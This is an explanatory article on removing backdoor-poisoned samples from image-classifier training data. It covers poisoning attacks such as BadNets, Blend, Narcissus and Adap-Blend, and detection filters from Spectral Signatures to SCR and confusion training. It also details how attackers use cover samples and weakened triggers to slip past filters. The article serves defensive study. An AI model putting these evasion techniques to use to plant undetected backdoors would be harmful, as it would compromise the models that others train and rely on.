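# Removing backdoor-poisoned training data with a small clean set and retraining: methods, failures and cost

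## The attack, and the procedure of training, filtering and retraining

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker plants a small number of altered samples in the training data of a machine-learning model. A model later trained on this data behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a hidden signal, called the trigger. Most research on the attack concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Attackers can also create backdoors in other ways, such as tampering with the weights of a finished model, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes poisoned data as the canonical and most intensively studied method.

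Some defences try to remove the poisoned samples from the dataset. The defender trains a first model on the suspect data, uses that model and a small set of trusted clean samples to identify samples that look poisoned, deletes them, and trains again on the rest.

### A running example

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and dogs. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker takes 150 training images from the other nine classes, stamps a small white square in the corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". Airplane is the target class, and the poisoning rate is 150 / 50,000 = 0.3%. The poisoned images make up 150 / 5,150 = 2.9% of the images now labelled "airplane". Papers quote both figures, so Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) define them separately in *An Overview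 of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*.

A picture of a cat contains nothing that suggests an airplane, but the 150 images all have the white square and no other images do. The easiest way for training to fit their labels is therefore to learn that the square means "airplane". In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of attack at this rate on ResNet18, a common image network with about 11 million parameters. The backdoored model classified 93.8% of ordinary test images correctly, against 94.1% for a model trained on unpoisoned data, and it assigned every triggered test image to the target class. A defender who checked only the accuracy on ordinary images would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

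### What the attacker can and cannot do

The fixed-patch attack goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), whose best-known example is a traffic-sign classifier that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it bears a particular sticker. The attacker in *BadNets* is more powerful than the one in the running example: a malicious trainer who can change any part of the training process, and whose victim either outsources training or downloads a trained model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a weaker attacker who can only add training samples, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might, and who knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. About 50 planted samples in a face-recognition set of some 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

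Filtering and retraining makes sense only against the weaker attacker, since a malicious trainer would skip the filter. In Qi and colleagues' version, this attacker may alter up to half of the training set but does not control the training or the environment where the model later runs. The attacker may also know the model's architecture, the training algorithm and any defence in place, which is a sensible assumption because a published defence is not secret. The defender has the whole dataset and may inspect it, alter it and train any number of models on it, but does not know which samples are poisoned or what the trigger looks like.

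### Kinds of attack

A filter that catches white squares may miss other triggers. Chen and colleagues also introduced the blended trigger, usually called Blend, which overlays a faint second picture on the whole image. If *x* is the image and *T* the trigger picture, the poisoned image is (1 − α)*x* + α*T*, with α typically about 0.2. This leaves no local patch to find, but every poisoned image still contains the same picture.

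Other attacks remove that regularity too. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (ISSBA), Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder network to hide a short text string in each image as invisible noise that differs from image to image. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend each image slightly along one fixed warping field, so the distortion is always the same but the changed pixels depend on the picture. They also add images warped in other, random ways with their true labels, which forces the network to learn the chosen warp rather than warping in general. Nguyen and Tran assumed an attacker who runs the training. The defence tests cited here plant WaNet's images through the data alone, and in that form the attack needs far more poison than a patch does. Qi and colleagues found that it stopped working below a poisoning rate of about 2%.

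All of these attacks mislabel their samples, so a person who looks through the data may notice a cat labelled "airplane". A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class. But the network can then learn to recognise an airplane by its wings and ignore the trigger. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, report that stamping an arbitrary trigger on target-class images of CIFAR-10 was ineffective until about 70% of the class was poisoned. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, needed less poison when they added a faint ramp or a sinusoidal stripe pattern (the attack is now known as SIG), but on handwritten digits the attack's success fell rapidly when less than 20% of the class was poisoned. The Narcissus attack optimises the trigger until a network recognises the pattern itself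 as the target class. It needs to poison 0.05% of the training set, or 25 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger benchmark, poisoning that share gave an attack success rate of 85.81%, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks.

The last group of attacks targets the filter directly by adding cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their true labels. In TaCT, from *Demon in the Variant* (2019), the trigger works only on images from one source class, and triggered images from certain other classes serve as cover. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, that choose the cover samples at random. If the attacker in the running example stamps another 150 images but keeps their true labels, the rule "white square means airplane"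 no longer fits the data. The network has to combine the square with other details of each picture, and its features for the poisoned images end up closer to those of clean ones.

Cover samples also lower the attack's success rate. With 150 poisoned images, Adap-Blend succeeded 89.0% of the time without cover samples, 76.5% with 150 and 56.5% with 450. To limit this drop, the attacker uses a weakened trigger in the training data (for Adap-Blend, a fainter picture with half of its pieces missing) and the full-strength trigger only on the finished model.

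The table gives the poisoning rates from the CIFAR-10 tests of confusion training, the main example of a filtering method. Those tests did not include Narcissus, so its rate comes from Zeng and colleagues.

| Attack | Trigger | Labels of poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Cover samples, share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | fixed patch | changed | 0.3% | none |
| Blend | faint picture over the whole image | changed | 0.3% | none |
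| ISSBA | invisible noise, different for each image | changed | 2.0% | none |
| WaNet | slight warp | changed | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| SIG | faint stripes | correct | 2.0% | none |
| Narcissus | optimised pattern | correct | 0.05% | none |
| TaCT | works on one source class only | changed | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Adap-Patch | one of four faint patches | changed | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Adap-Blend | part of a faint picture | changed | 0.3% | 0.6% |

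SIG's 2.0% is larger than it looks, since it amounts to 1,000 images, a fifth of the target class. The last two rows also contain a small inconsistency. The paper that introduced these attacks uses two cover samples per poisoned image for Adap-Patch and one for Adap-Blend, but the later tests use one for Adap-Patch and two for Adap-Blend.

### The procedure in outline

1. **Obtain a clean set.** The defender collects a few trusted samples from a source beyond the attacker's reach, for instance photographs taken in house. For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues used 2,000 images by default and as few as 250. They drew them at random from the 10,000 test images and kept the remainder for evaluation.
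2. **Train a first model on the suspect data.** The defender will throw this model away, so its accuracy matters only as far as it helps to expose the poison.
3. **Score every training sample.** The score depends on the image, its label and the first model. It may be the image's features, the vector of numbers by which the network represents it in an inner layer, or simply whether the model's prediction agrees with the label.
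4. **Remove the suspicious samples.** A decision rule turns each score into "keep" or "delete". The aim is to catch as much poison as possible while holding the loss of clean data under some limit.
5. **Train the final model** from scratch on what remains.

The clean set alone is too small to train an accurate classifier, though it may be enough to show how clean images behave in the first model. For CIFAR-10, a clean set of 2,000 images is 4% of the training data, or 200 images per class, and a set of 250 has 25 per class. A defender with tens of thousands of trusted images could train on those and discard the suspect data, making the procedure unnecessary.

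### Four measures

Two measures describe the filter and two the final model. Qi and colleagues report the following averages over three runs for the running example, with confusion training as the filter.

The *detection rate* (true positive rate, TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that the filter flags. Here it flagged all 150, a detection rate of 100%.

The *false removal rate* (false positive rate, FPR) is the share of clean samples that the filter flags. It was 1.0%, or about 500 of the 49,850 clean images. The filter deleted about 650 images in total, more than three quarters of them clean. When poison is this rare, even a 1% false removal rate removes more clean images than there were poisoned ones. About 49,350 images remained for training the final model.

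The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. After 2,000 images are set aside as the clean set, 8,000 test images remain, and about 7,200 of them are not airplanes. Before filtering, the model classified all of these as airplanes when the square was added. After filtering and retraining, it misclassified 0.8% of them this way, or about 58. Ordinary mistakes would produce roughly the same rate, since a model that errs on 6.8% of images, with its errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes, puts just under 0.8% of images in any one wrong class.

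*Clean accuracy*, the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly, fell from 93.8% to 93.2%, or from 7,504 to 7,456 of the 8,000 images.

Comparing attack success rates across papers requires checking how each paper defines the rate. Abbasi and colleagues define it as a share of all test inputs, including those from the target class. By that formula, even a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, because it correctly classifies images of the target class, airplanes.

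A filter that catches two thirds of the poisoned images may still leave the backdoor largely effective. In tests on a smaller network, Qi and colleagues found that 150 Blend images gave an attack success rate of 89.0%, and 50 still gave 69.7%. The paper on confusion training counts a filter as successful if its detection rate is above 80%, and a defence as successful if the final attack success rate is below 20%. Both thresholds are conventions, and outside the laboratory a defender can measure only clean accuracy, because the other three figures require knowing which samples are poisoned or what the trigger is.

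### Why filter the data and not repair the model

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and some defences instead try to remove the backdoor from a finished, possibly backdoored model. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences by stage and lists each one's inputs and outputs. Poison detection before training takes in a dataset and returns a cleaned dataset and a suspicious one, while repair after training takes in one model and returns one model.

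In the running example, repairing the model can work as well as filtering the data. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, left a clean accuracy of 93.7% and an attack success rate of 1.0%. But against Blend, Neural Cleanse left an average attack success rate of 63.2%, with large variation between runs, compared with 1.6% after filtering by confusion training. Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, did not remove even the patch backdoor. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, and clean accuracy fell to 83.5%. Qi and colleagues attribute this poor performance to the low poisoning rates in their tests. Because they also proposed confusion training, their comparisons are better evidence that repair can fail than of how the methods rank.

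The stronger reason to filter the data rather than repair the model is that the cleaned data can be used to train other models. Qi and colleagues used a small network, ResNet18, to clean poisoned versions of ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. ResNet18 retrained on the cleaned data reached a clean accuracy of about 67.5%. ViT-B/16, a much larger network of a different design, reached about 80.7% when trained on the same data, with an attack success rate of zero. Even an imperfect filter can supply a batch of likely poison, which some other defences need to suppress the backdoor during training. However, a user who has downloaded a trained model without its training data has nothing to filter and can only repair the model.

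### Two ways to train the first model

Filtering methods differ most in the second step of the procedure. Post-hoc detection trains the first model normally, so the backdoor forms, and then checks the trained model for traces of the poison. Proactive detection changes the training to make the model treat poisoned and clean samples differently. For example, confusion training mixes in clean images with deliberately wrong labels.

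## Finding poison in the statistics of an ordinarily trained model

A post-hoc filter starts from the features of an ordinarily trained first model, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers per image from a late layer. In the running example, the defender records these features for every image labelled "airplane". The 5,000 real airplanes and the 150 stamped images form two clusters with the same label. If the clusters are far enough apart, the defender can use statistics to pick out the smaller one without knowing the trigger.

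However, real airplanes also differ from one another, and this variation can hide the gap between the clouds. Five filters differ mainly in how they account for this variation. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE use only the suspect data, while SCAn, Beatrix and SCR need a clean set.

### The direction of greatest variance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, measured each image along the direction in which the features of its class vary most, called the top principal direction. Let *h* be an image's features, *m* the mean features of all images with the same label, and *v* a vector of length one along the top direction. The score is

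τ = ((*h* − *m*) · *v*)²

or the squared distance from the mean along that direction. The defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes one and a half times that number from each class, starting with the highest scores, and retrains. The method needs no clean set, but it does need the limit.

Poison can change the top direction because it adds variance along the line between the mean of the clean features and the mean of the poisoned ones. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, the two means are a distance Δ apart, and both groups are equally spread out, the variance of the whole class along that line is the clean variance plus ε(1 − ε)Δ². The poison adds no variance at right angles to the line. If the extra term is large enough, the top direction turns towards the line.

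Tran and colleagues proved that this works whenever Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. Some cut-off on the score then misclassifies less than a fraction ε of each group. In the running example ε is 2.9%, so the guarantee requires the means to be about 14σ apart. With 500 poisoned images in the class, 8σ would be enough. The bound is pessimistic because it uses only the means and variances of the features, but it shows why rare poison is hard to find, because halving ε doubles the squared distance required.

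In the first tests, Tran and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 mislabelled images marked with a coloured pixel or a small shape. In most runs, fewer than ten poisoned images remained after filtering. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained model misclassified only 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poison. The same calculation on raw pixels failed, so the method depends on the network to amplify the trigger.

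Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the filter fails against slightly different attacks. In one test, 250 images with a single altered pixel gave an attack success rate of 89.0%, and filtering and retraining left it at 88.0%. With 125 images, the defence raised the rate from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the filter deleted clean images and kept the poison. The poisoned features differed from the clean ones along a direction in which clean features vary little, and the top direction did not align with it.

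### Why a clean covariance helps

Suppose a class has 5,000 images, each described by two features. Among clean images, the first feature has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. Fifty images, or 1%, are poisoned, and the poison shifts their second feature by 5. This adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 25, or about 0.25, to that feature's variance.

| Data | Variance of first feature | Variance of second feature |
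|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 100 | 1 |
| All images | 100 | 1.25 |
| All images, whitened with the clean covariance | 1 | 1.25 |
| All images, whitened with their own covariance | 1 | 1 |

The top direction is the first feature, since 100 is far more than 1.25. Poisoned and clean images have the same distribution on that feature, so the score separates them no better than chance.

Whitening rescales the data so that clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. In this example, that means dividing the first feature by its standard deviation, 10, and leaving the second unchanged. The second feature now has the larger variance, and the poisoned images lie five standard deviations from the clean mean. If the features follow a bell curve, a cut-off at 2.5 standard deviations catches about 99% of the poison and flags about 60 of the 4,950 clean images.

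Real features are also correlated with one another, so whitening uses their covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The whitened features are Σ^(−1/2)(*h* − μ), where μ is the clean mean. The defender does not know the clean Σ and cannot use the covariance of the suspect data instead, because whitening with it removes the excess variance that reveals the poison, as the last row of the table shows. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains more generally that after such whitening the variance is the same in every direction, so the top direction is random.

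SPECTRE solves this without a clean set. It estimates the clean mean and covariance from the suspect data with a robust estimator, whose error stays small even if an attacker chose a small share of the samples. This guarantee assumes that clean features follow a bell curve and that the number of samples grows with the square of the number of features. CIFAR-10 has far too few samples for this, with 5,000 images per class and 4,096 features in the network that Hayase and colleagues used. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the features to fewer dimensions and chooses the number of dimensions automatically. The defender must supply the share of the data that is poisoned.

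After whitening, there are two obvious ways to score an image, and both have a weakness. One is the squared length of its whitened features. In 100 dimensions this averages 100 for clean images, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a shift of 5 adds only 25 and is easy to miss. The other is the squared projection on the top direction, which misses poison spread over several directions. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy (QUE) score:

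τ = *z*ᵀ*Qz* / Tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp(α(*C* − *I*) / (‖*C*‖ − 1))

Here *z* is the whitened feature vector, *C* is the covariance of all whitened features, *I* is the identity matrix, ‖*C*‖ is the variance along the top direction, and Tr(*Q*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *Q*. Setting α to 0 gives the squared length divided by the number of dimensions, and letting α grow without limit gives the projection. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4.

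Tests in the SPECTRE paper confirm the two-feature example on real features. Of 125 images with one altered pixel, the filter removed none without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 after whitening with the robust estimate. Retraining after SPECTRE brought the success rate of every pixel and stripe attack in the paper to 0.4% or less.

### Estimating natural variation from clean images

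A clean set offers a more direct way to learn the covariance of clean data, but 200 clean airplane images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for several hundred features.

SCAn, the filter that *Demon in the Variant* introduced together with the TaCT attack, avoids this problem by pooling the classes. It treats an image's features as a sum, *r* = μ + *e*. The identity μ is the same for all images in a class, and the variation *e* follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, μ would represent whose face it is, and *e* the pose, expression and lighting. If people smile in much the same way, photographs of other people can be used to estimate how one person's photographs should vary. SCAn therefore uses all the clean images to estimate a single covariance matrix *S* for the variation. It does this with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating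 hidden quantities, here the identities, and the parameters that depend on them.

SCAn then checks whether each class in the suspect data looks like one group or two. It splits the class at random, estimates the centre of each half, reassigns every image to the group it fits better, and repeats this until the groups are stable. The test statistic is

*J* = Σ [(*r* − μ)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*r* − μ) − (*r* − μ′)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*r* − μ′)]

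where the sum runs over the images in the class, μ is the centre of the whole class and μ′ the centre of the group to which the image belongs. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ has the effect of whitening. *J* therefore measures how much closer the images lie to their centre, in whitened distance, when the class has two centres instead of one. Two centres always fit somewhat better, even in a clean class, so SCAn compares each *J* with the median over all classes and flags those far above it.

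On GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of the unattacked classes when set to catch 95% of those attacked with TaCT. Activation Clustering, an older filter that divides each class into two clusters without using clean data, wrongly flagged 77.5%.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, objected to the assumptions behind both SPECTRE and SCAn. In one backdoored network, about 60% of the features did not follow a bell curve. The mean also separates poisoned from clean images less well when the trigger changes from image to image, as in ISSBA. Their filter, Beatrix, instead uses a Gram matrix to record which activations occur together. A layer of an image network has many channels, each of which responds to one visual pattern and produces a map of where it occurs in the picture. The Gram matrix has an entry for each pair of channels.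 If their maps, written as lists of numbers, are *a* and *b*, the entry is the inner product *a* · *b*. If both channels are active at the same spot, so that *a* = *b* = (3, 0, 0), the entry is 9. If the second channel responds elsewhere, with *b* = (0, 3, 0), the entry is 0, although each channel's average activation is unchanged. Beatrix also uses higher-order versions, which raise the activations to a power *p* before multiplying and take the *p*-th root afterwards, so that strong activations count for more.

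Beatrix learns what Gram matrices normally look like from the clean images of each class, then scores an image by how far its Gram matrices deviate from that norm. It reached an F1 score of 91.1% against triggers that vary by image, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.) Ma and colleagues designed it mainly to catch triggered inputs to a deployed model, but later papers also test it as a filter for training data.

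### Reconstructing each image from clean ones

SCAn and Beatrix summarise the variation within a class with statistics that are the same for every image. *SCR* (semantic counterfactual residualization; Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the clean set to estimate, for each image, the features that a similar clean image should have.

The defender trains a ResNet18 on the suspect data and extracts features for both the suspect images and the clean references. SCR then reconstructs each suspect image's features *h* as a weighted average of clean references *g* with the same label. It chooses the weights *w* to minimise

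‖*h* − Σ *w g*‖² + λ‖*w*‖²

where no weight may be negative and the weights must add up to 1. The λ term discourages reliance on a few references. The difference between an image's features and its reconstruction is called the residual.

In the earlier two-feature example, suppose the clean references include (−10, 0) and (10, 0), leaving out the λ term. A poisoned image at (4, 5) has its best reconstruction at (4, 0), with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so its residual is (0, 5). A clean image at (−7, 1) has the residual (0, 1). SCR has removed the large natural variation along the first feature without estimating a covariance. The reconstruction cannot reach the poisoned point itself because a weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the references.

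A large residual alone does not prove poisoning, since a clean image may show something that no reference does. SCR therefore looks for many images in a class whose residuals are shifted in the same direction. For each class it uses EM to fit a mixture of two bell-shaped clouds,

(1 − π) N(0, *I*) + π N(*u*, *I*)

The first cloud is centred on zero, where clean residuals should lie. The second is centred on a shift *u* that SCR has to find, and π is the share of images in this second cloud.

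SCR next scores each class. It divides the length of *u* by the square root of the number of features, subtracts the median of this figure over all classes, and divides the result by the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much a typical class differs from the median. By default, SCR treats classes that score above 10 as suspicious and keeps every image in the others. In the suspicious classes, it scores each image by the length of its residual in the direction of *u* and flags images that score above a threshold calculated from the clean references.

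| Filter | What it looks for | What it estimates from the clean set | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | extreme values along the top direction | (no clean set) | upper limit on the number of poisoned images |
| SPECTRE | extreme values after whitening | (no clean set) | poisoned share |
| SCAn | classes made up of two groups | covariance of the variation within classes | similar variation in all classes |
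| Beatrix | unusual combinations of activations | normal Gram matrices for each class | – |
| SCR | a shared shift in the residuals | a reconstruction of every image, and the threshold | a single target class |

Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. They gave it 30 clean references per class and averaged the results over ten runs. SCR detected at least 98.2% of the poison in all thirty settings and removed nothing from the unpoisoned datasets. With three other network architectures, the average detection rate stayed above 98.9%, and retraining on the filtered data brought the average attack success rate below 1%.

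They also changed one part of the method at a time. Each cell in the table gives the average detection and false removal rates, in percent.

| Version of SCR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |
| Mean of all references as the reconstruction | 90.5 / 0.6 | 77.5 / 0.0 | 44.4 / 0.0 |
| Nearest reference as the reconstruction | 18.1 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
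| Mean of the five nearest references | 80.1 / 0.4 | 88.4 / 0.0 | 65.6 / 0.0 |
| No screening of classes | 99.8 / 47.1 | 99.9 / 56.2 | 99.8 / 63.0 |
| Score by length of residual, ignoring direction | 70.2 / 0.7 | 16.0 / 0.0 | 25.5 / 0.0 |

The individual weights matter, most of all on the datasets with many classes. The screening matters too, because without it SCR would delete about half of the clean data. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR fits the shift to the same images that it then scores, so even in a clean class it finds some accidental direction along which those images score higher than the references.

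The average false removal rate is low, but in some cases many clean images were removed. Against TaCT on CIFAR-10, the rate was 5.9%, or about 2,900 of 49,000 clean images. If all of these came from the target class, that class lost more than half of its clean images.

### How the filters fare in later tests

Each of these filters did well in the paper that proposed it, but most did much worse in later tests. In *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three of them alongside their own filter, AGPD, which compares the gradients of the class score with respect to a layer's activations. The table compares their average results with those of Yang and colleagues, again as detection rate and false removal rate in percent.

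| Test | Dataset | Attacks | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 10.7 / 2.6 | – | 72.8 / 0.6 | 23.9 / 8.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 13.2 / 0.3 | – | 79.1 / 0.0 | 27.2 / 9.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 12 | – | 86.0 / 3.1 | 40.0 / 0.0 | 81.2 / 3.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 9 | – | 65.6 / 0.6 | 65.9 / 0.0 | 37.4 / 3.7 |
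| Yang and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 9 | – | 66.1 / 0.3 | 65.7 / 0.0 | 53.7 / 10.6 |

Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the exact number of poisoned images, which helped it in these tests. SCAn's averages combine two very different outcomes. In 17 of the 30 settings, it identified the attacked class and found at least 90% of the poison without removing any clean images. In the other 13, it missed the class and found none of the poison.

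The two tests gave very different results for some methods. Against SIG on CIFAR-10, Beatrix detected none of the poison in one test and 99.4% in the other. SCAn found 96.0% of BadNets images in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, but missed the poisoned class when Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data. The tests used different networks and attack settings, which evidently matter as much as the choice of filter. SCAn even missed TaCT, the attack it was designed to catch, on all three of Yang and colleagues' datasets. On CIFAR-10, they used the same amounts of poison (2%) and cover (3%) as *Demon in the Variant*, where SCAn made no mistakes at the same detection threshold of 95%. One difference is that SCAn had 1,000 clean images in *Demon in the Variant* and 300 in Yang and colleagues' test.

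AGPD detected an average of 96.7% of the poison on CIFAR-10 in its own paper, but in tests by Yang and colleagues it detected 71.2% on CIFAR-10 and 43.3% on CIFAR-100. This drop is a reason for caution about SCR, whose results so far come from its own authors.

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared earlier filters, including Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Beatrix, in 56 settings. Detection varied greatly with the attack and was worse when the poisoning rate was very low or very high, such as 0.05% or 20%. All the earlier filters missed a clean-label attack with an optimised, nearly invisible trigger. Yang and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 1% on CIFAR-10, and even 1% is more than three times the rate in the running example.

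On their other datasets, poisoned images often made up half or more of their class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a poisoning rate of 1% adds 500 poisoned images to 500 clean ones, and a rate of 5% adds 2,500. This probably explains part of SPECTRE's poor results there, because robust estimation assumes that most of the data is clean. When a class consists of two groups of similar size, a defender cannot tell from the suspect data alone which group is poisoned, but can with a few trusted images from the clean set.

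### Cover samples and the gap between the clouds

All five filters work only if the poisoned images differ from the clean ones in the first model's features. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, which introduced Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, calls this the latent separability assumption. These attacks violate the assumption by planting a working backdoor while keeping the two groups' features close together.

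Experiments in *Demon in the Variant* help to explain how cover samples do this. Without cover samples, the trigger largely determines an image's features. On GTSRB, poisoning 200 images from a single class of sign produced a model that classified 54.6% of triggered images from all classes as the target class. When the trigger was placed on random pictures with no traffic sign, the figure was 98.7%. The network had learned a rule that ignored the rest of the picture, so the features of poisoned images clustered together, away from those of clean images.

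That rule fails when the attack includes cover samples. In another test, attack images from one source class made up 2% of the data, and cover images from other classes made up 0.1%. The backdoor worked on 97.0% of triggered images from the source class, but on only 12.1% of those from other classes. In a plot of the top two directions, the poisoned images overlapped with the clean images of the target class.

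In the two-feature example, if cover samples reduce the shift from 5 to 2, the poison adds only 0.04 to the variance of the second feature. Whitening can reveal a gap hidden by natural variation, but here the groups overlap even with a perfect clean covariance, because the attacker has shrunk the gap itself. A cut-off at two standard deviations then catches half of the 50 poisoned images and also flags about 225 clean ones.

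Qi and colleagues see this as a general weakness of post-hoc detection, because it relies on traces that the attacker can weaken by using less poison or by designing the attack to suppress them.

SCR is the strongest counterexample so far. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it detected between 98.6% and 100% of the poison from each of the three attacks that use cover samples (Adap-Blend, TaCT and WaNet) on every dataset. The older filters did much worse against Adap-Blend.

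| Filter against Adap-Blend | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 83.4% | 17.2% | 56.0% |
| SCAn | class missed | class missed | class missed |
| Beatrix | 40.8% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| SCR | 98.6% | 99.8% | 98.7% |

These results suggest that cover samples often leave a gap between poisoned and clean images that is small compared with natural variation but consistent from image to image. Subtracting a separate reconstruction for each image can expose it. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with BAAT, a clean-label attack that uses no cover samples. Its poisoned images overlap with clean ones in the original features but separate from them in the residuals.

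It is less certain whether SCR answers the objection in principle. The tests included only attacks with a success rate above 80%, but an attacker can add more cover samples and accept a lower rate. A backdoor that works half the time is still dangerous, and its poison should be harder to find. The Adap-Blend attack on CIFAR-10 also used 1% poison, compared with 0.3% in the tests of confusion training. None of the twelve attacks was designed to defeat SCR. Yang and colleagues tested such an attack separately, and the averages above do not include it. Such an attack would have to bring the poisoned features within the range of the clean references, or make their residuals point in different directions.

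### Attacks on several classes at once

SCR assumes that the attacker has a single target class, because its screening step flags classes that stand out from the median. If two or three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were targets, the median would still come from clean classes, and the screening could in principle work. In an all-to-all attack, however, every class is a target. A triggered airplane is labeled as an automobile, a triggered automobile as a bird, and so on. The residuals of all classes may then contain a shift of similar size, in which case no class stands out and SCR keeps all the poison.

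No published test has run this attack against SCR, but SCAn, which also compares classes with their median, has been tested against it. Yuan and colleagues ran two all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, and SCAn detected 0% of the poison in both. In *Demon in the Variant*, when the clean set was 1% of the training data, SCAn began to miss attacked classes on GTSRB at eight triggers, each with its own target class. The paper argues that attacking more than half of the classes would expose the attacker. On ImageNet, such an attack lowered clean accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%. The all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 were less conspicuous, since the backdoored models kept clean accuracies of 91.9% and 93.5%, close to those under single-target attacks. These attacks succeeded 74.4% and 87.8% of the time.

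A comparison with the median can still work against all-to-all attacks. AGPD applies one to a different measurement and detected more than 97% of the poison in both such attacks. Yang and colleagues leave the use of SCR against attacks with several targets to future work. A defender who suspects such an attack cannot simply skip the screening, because SCR would then delete between 47% and 63% of the clean data.

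## Confusion training: making clean data hard to learn

The filters described so far all depend on traces that an attacker can weaken, for instance with cover samples. Qi and colleagues argue that the defender need not settle for whatever traces the attacker leaves. The attacker can no longer interfere after handing over the dataset, while the defender can relabel images, add new ones and train in any way. They call this the defender's "home field" advantage.

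They frame the argument as an optimisation problem. A post-hoc defender trains a model normally, then looks for the decision rule with the highest detection rate that keeps false removals under some limit. A proactive defender chooses the training procedure as well as the rule. Ordinary training remains one of the choices, so the best possible detection rate is at least as high as the post-hoc defender's, though a badly chosen procedure can do worse than ordinary training. Because the procedure is chosen for detection, the first model doesn't need to be accurate. Confusion training deliberately produces a model that misclassifies ordinary images but still predicts the attacker's label when the trigger is present.

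### One round of training

The defender first trains a network on the whole suspect dataset in the ordinary way, so the backdoor forms. Qi and colleagues found that starting from this backdoored network makes the next stage more stable. That stage consists of 6,000 further training steps. In each step the defender

1. draws a random batch of suspect images, with the labels they came with;
2. draws a second random batch from the clean set, called the confusion batch;
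3. gives every image in the confusion batch a random wrong label;
4. adjusts the network slightly to reduce a weighted average of its losses on the two batches.

The weighted average is

loss = (1/λ) ℓ(suspect batch) + ((λ − 1)/λ) ℓ(confusion batch)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is large when the network gives a low probability to an image's label. Qi and colleagues set the confusion factor λ to 20, so the suspect batch has a weight of 1/20, or 5%, and the wrongly labelled batch has the other 95%. After the last step, the defender runs the network on every suspect image and flags the images whose predicted class still agrees with their label.

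This test does not flag clean images because the confusion batch outweighs their correct labels. In the running example, photographs similar to an ordinary airplane photograph appear in both batches. The suspect batch labels them "airplane", with a weight of 5%. The confusion batch spreads their labels over the nine other classes, which share a weight of 95%, or 10.6% each. If the network cannot distinguish the two groups, it minimises its loss by giving each class a probability equal to its weight. "Airplane" then becomes the least likely of the ten classes, so the prediction disagrees with the label and the defender keeps the photograph.

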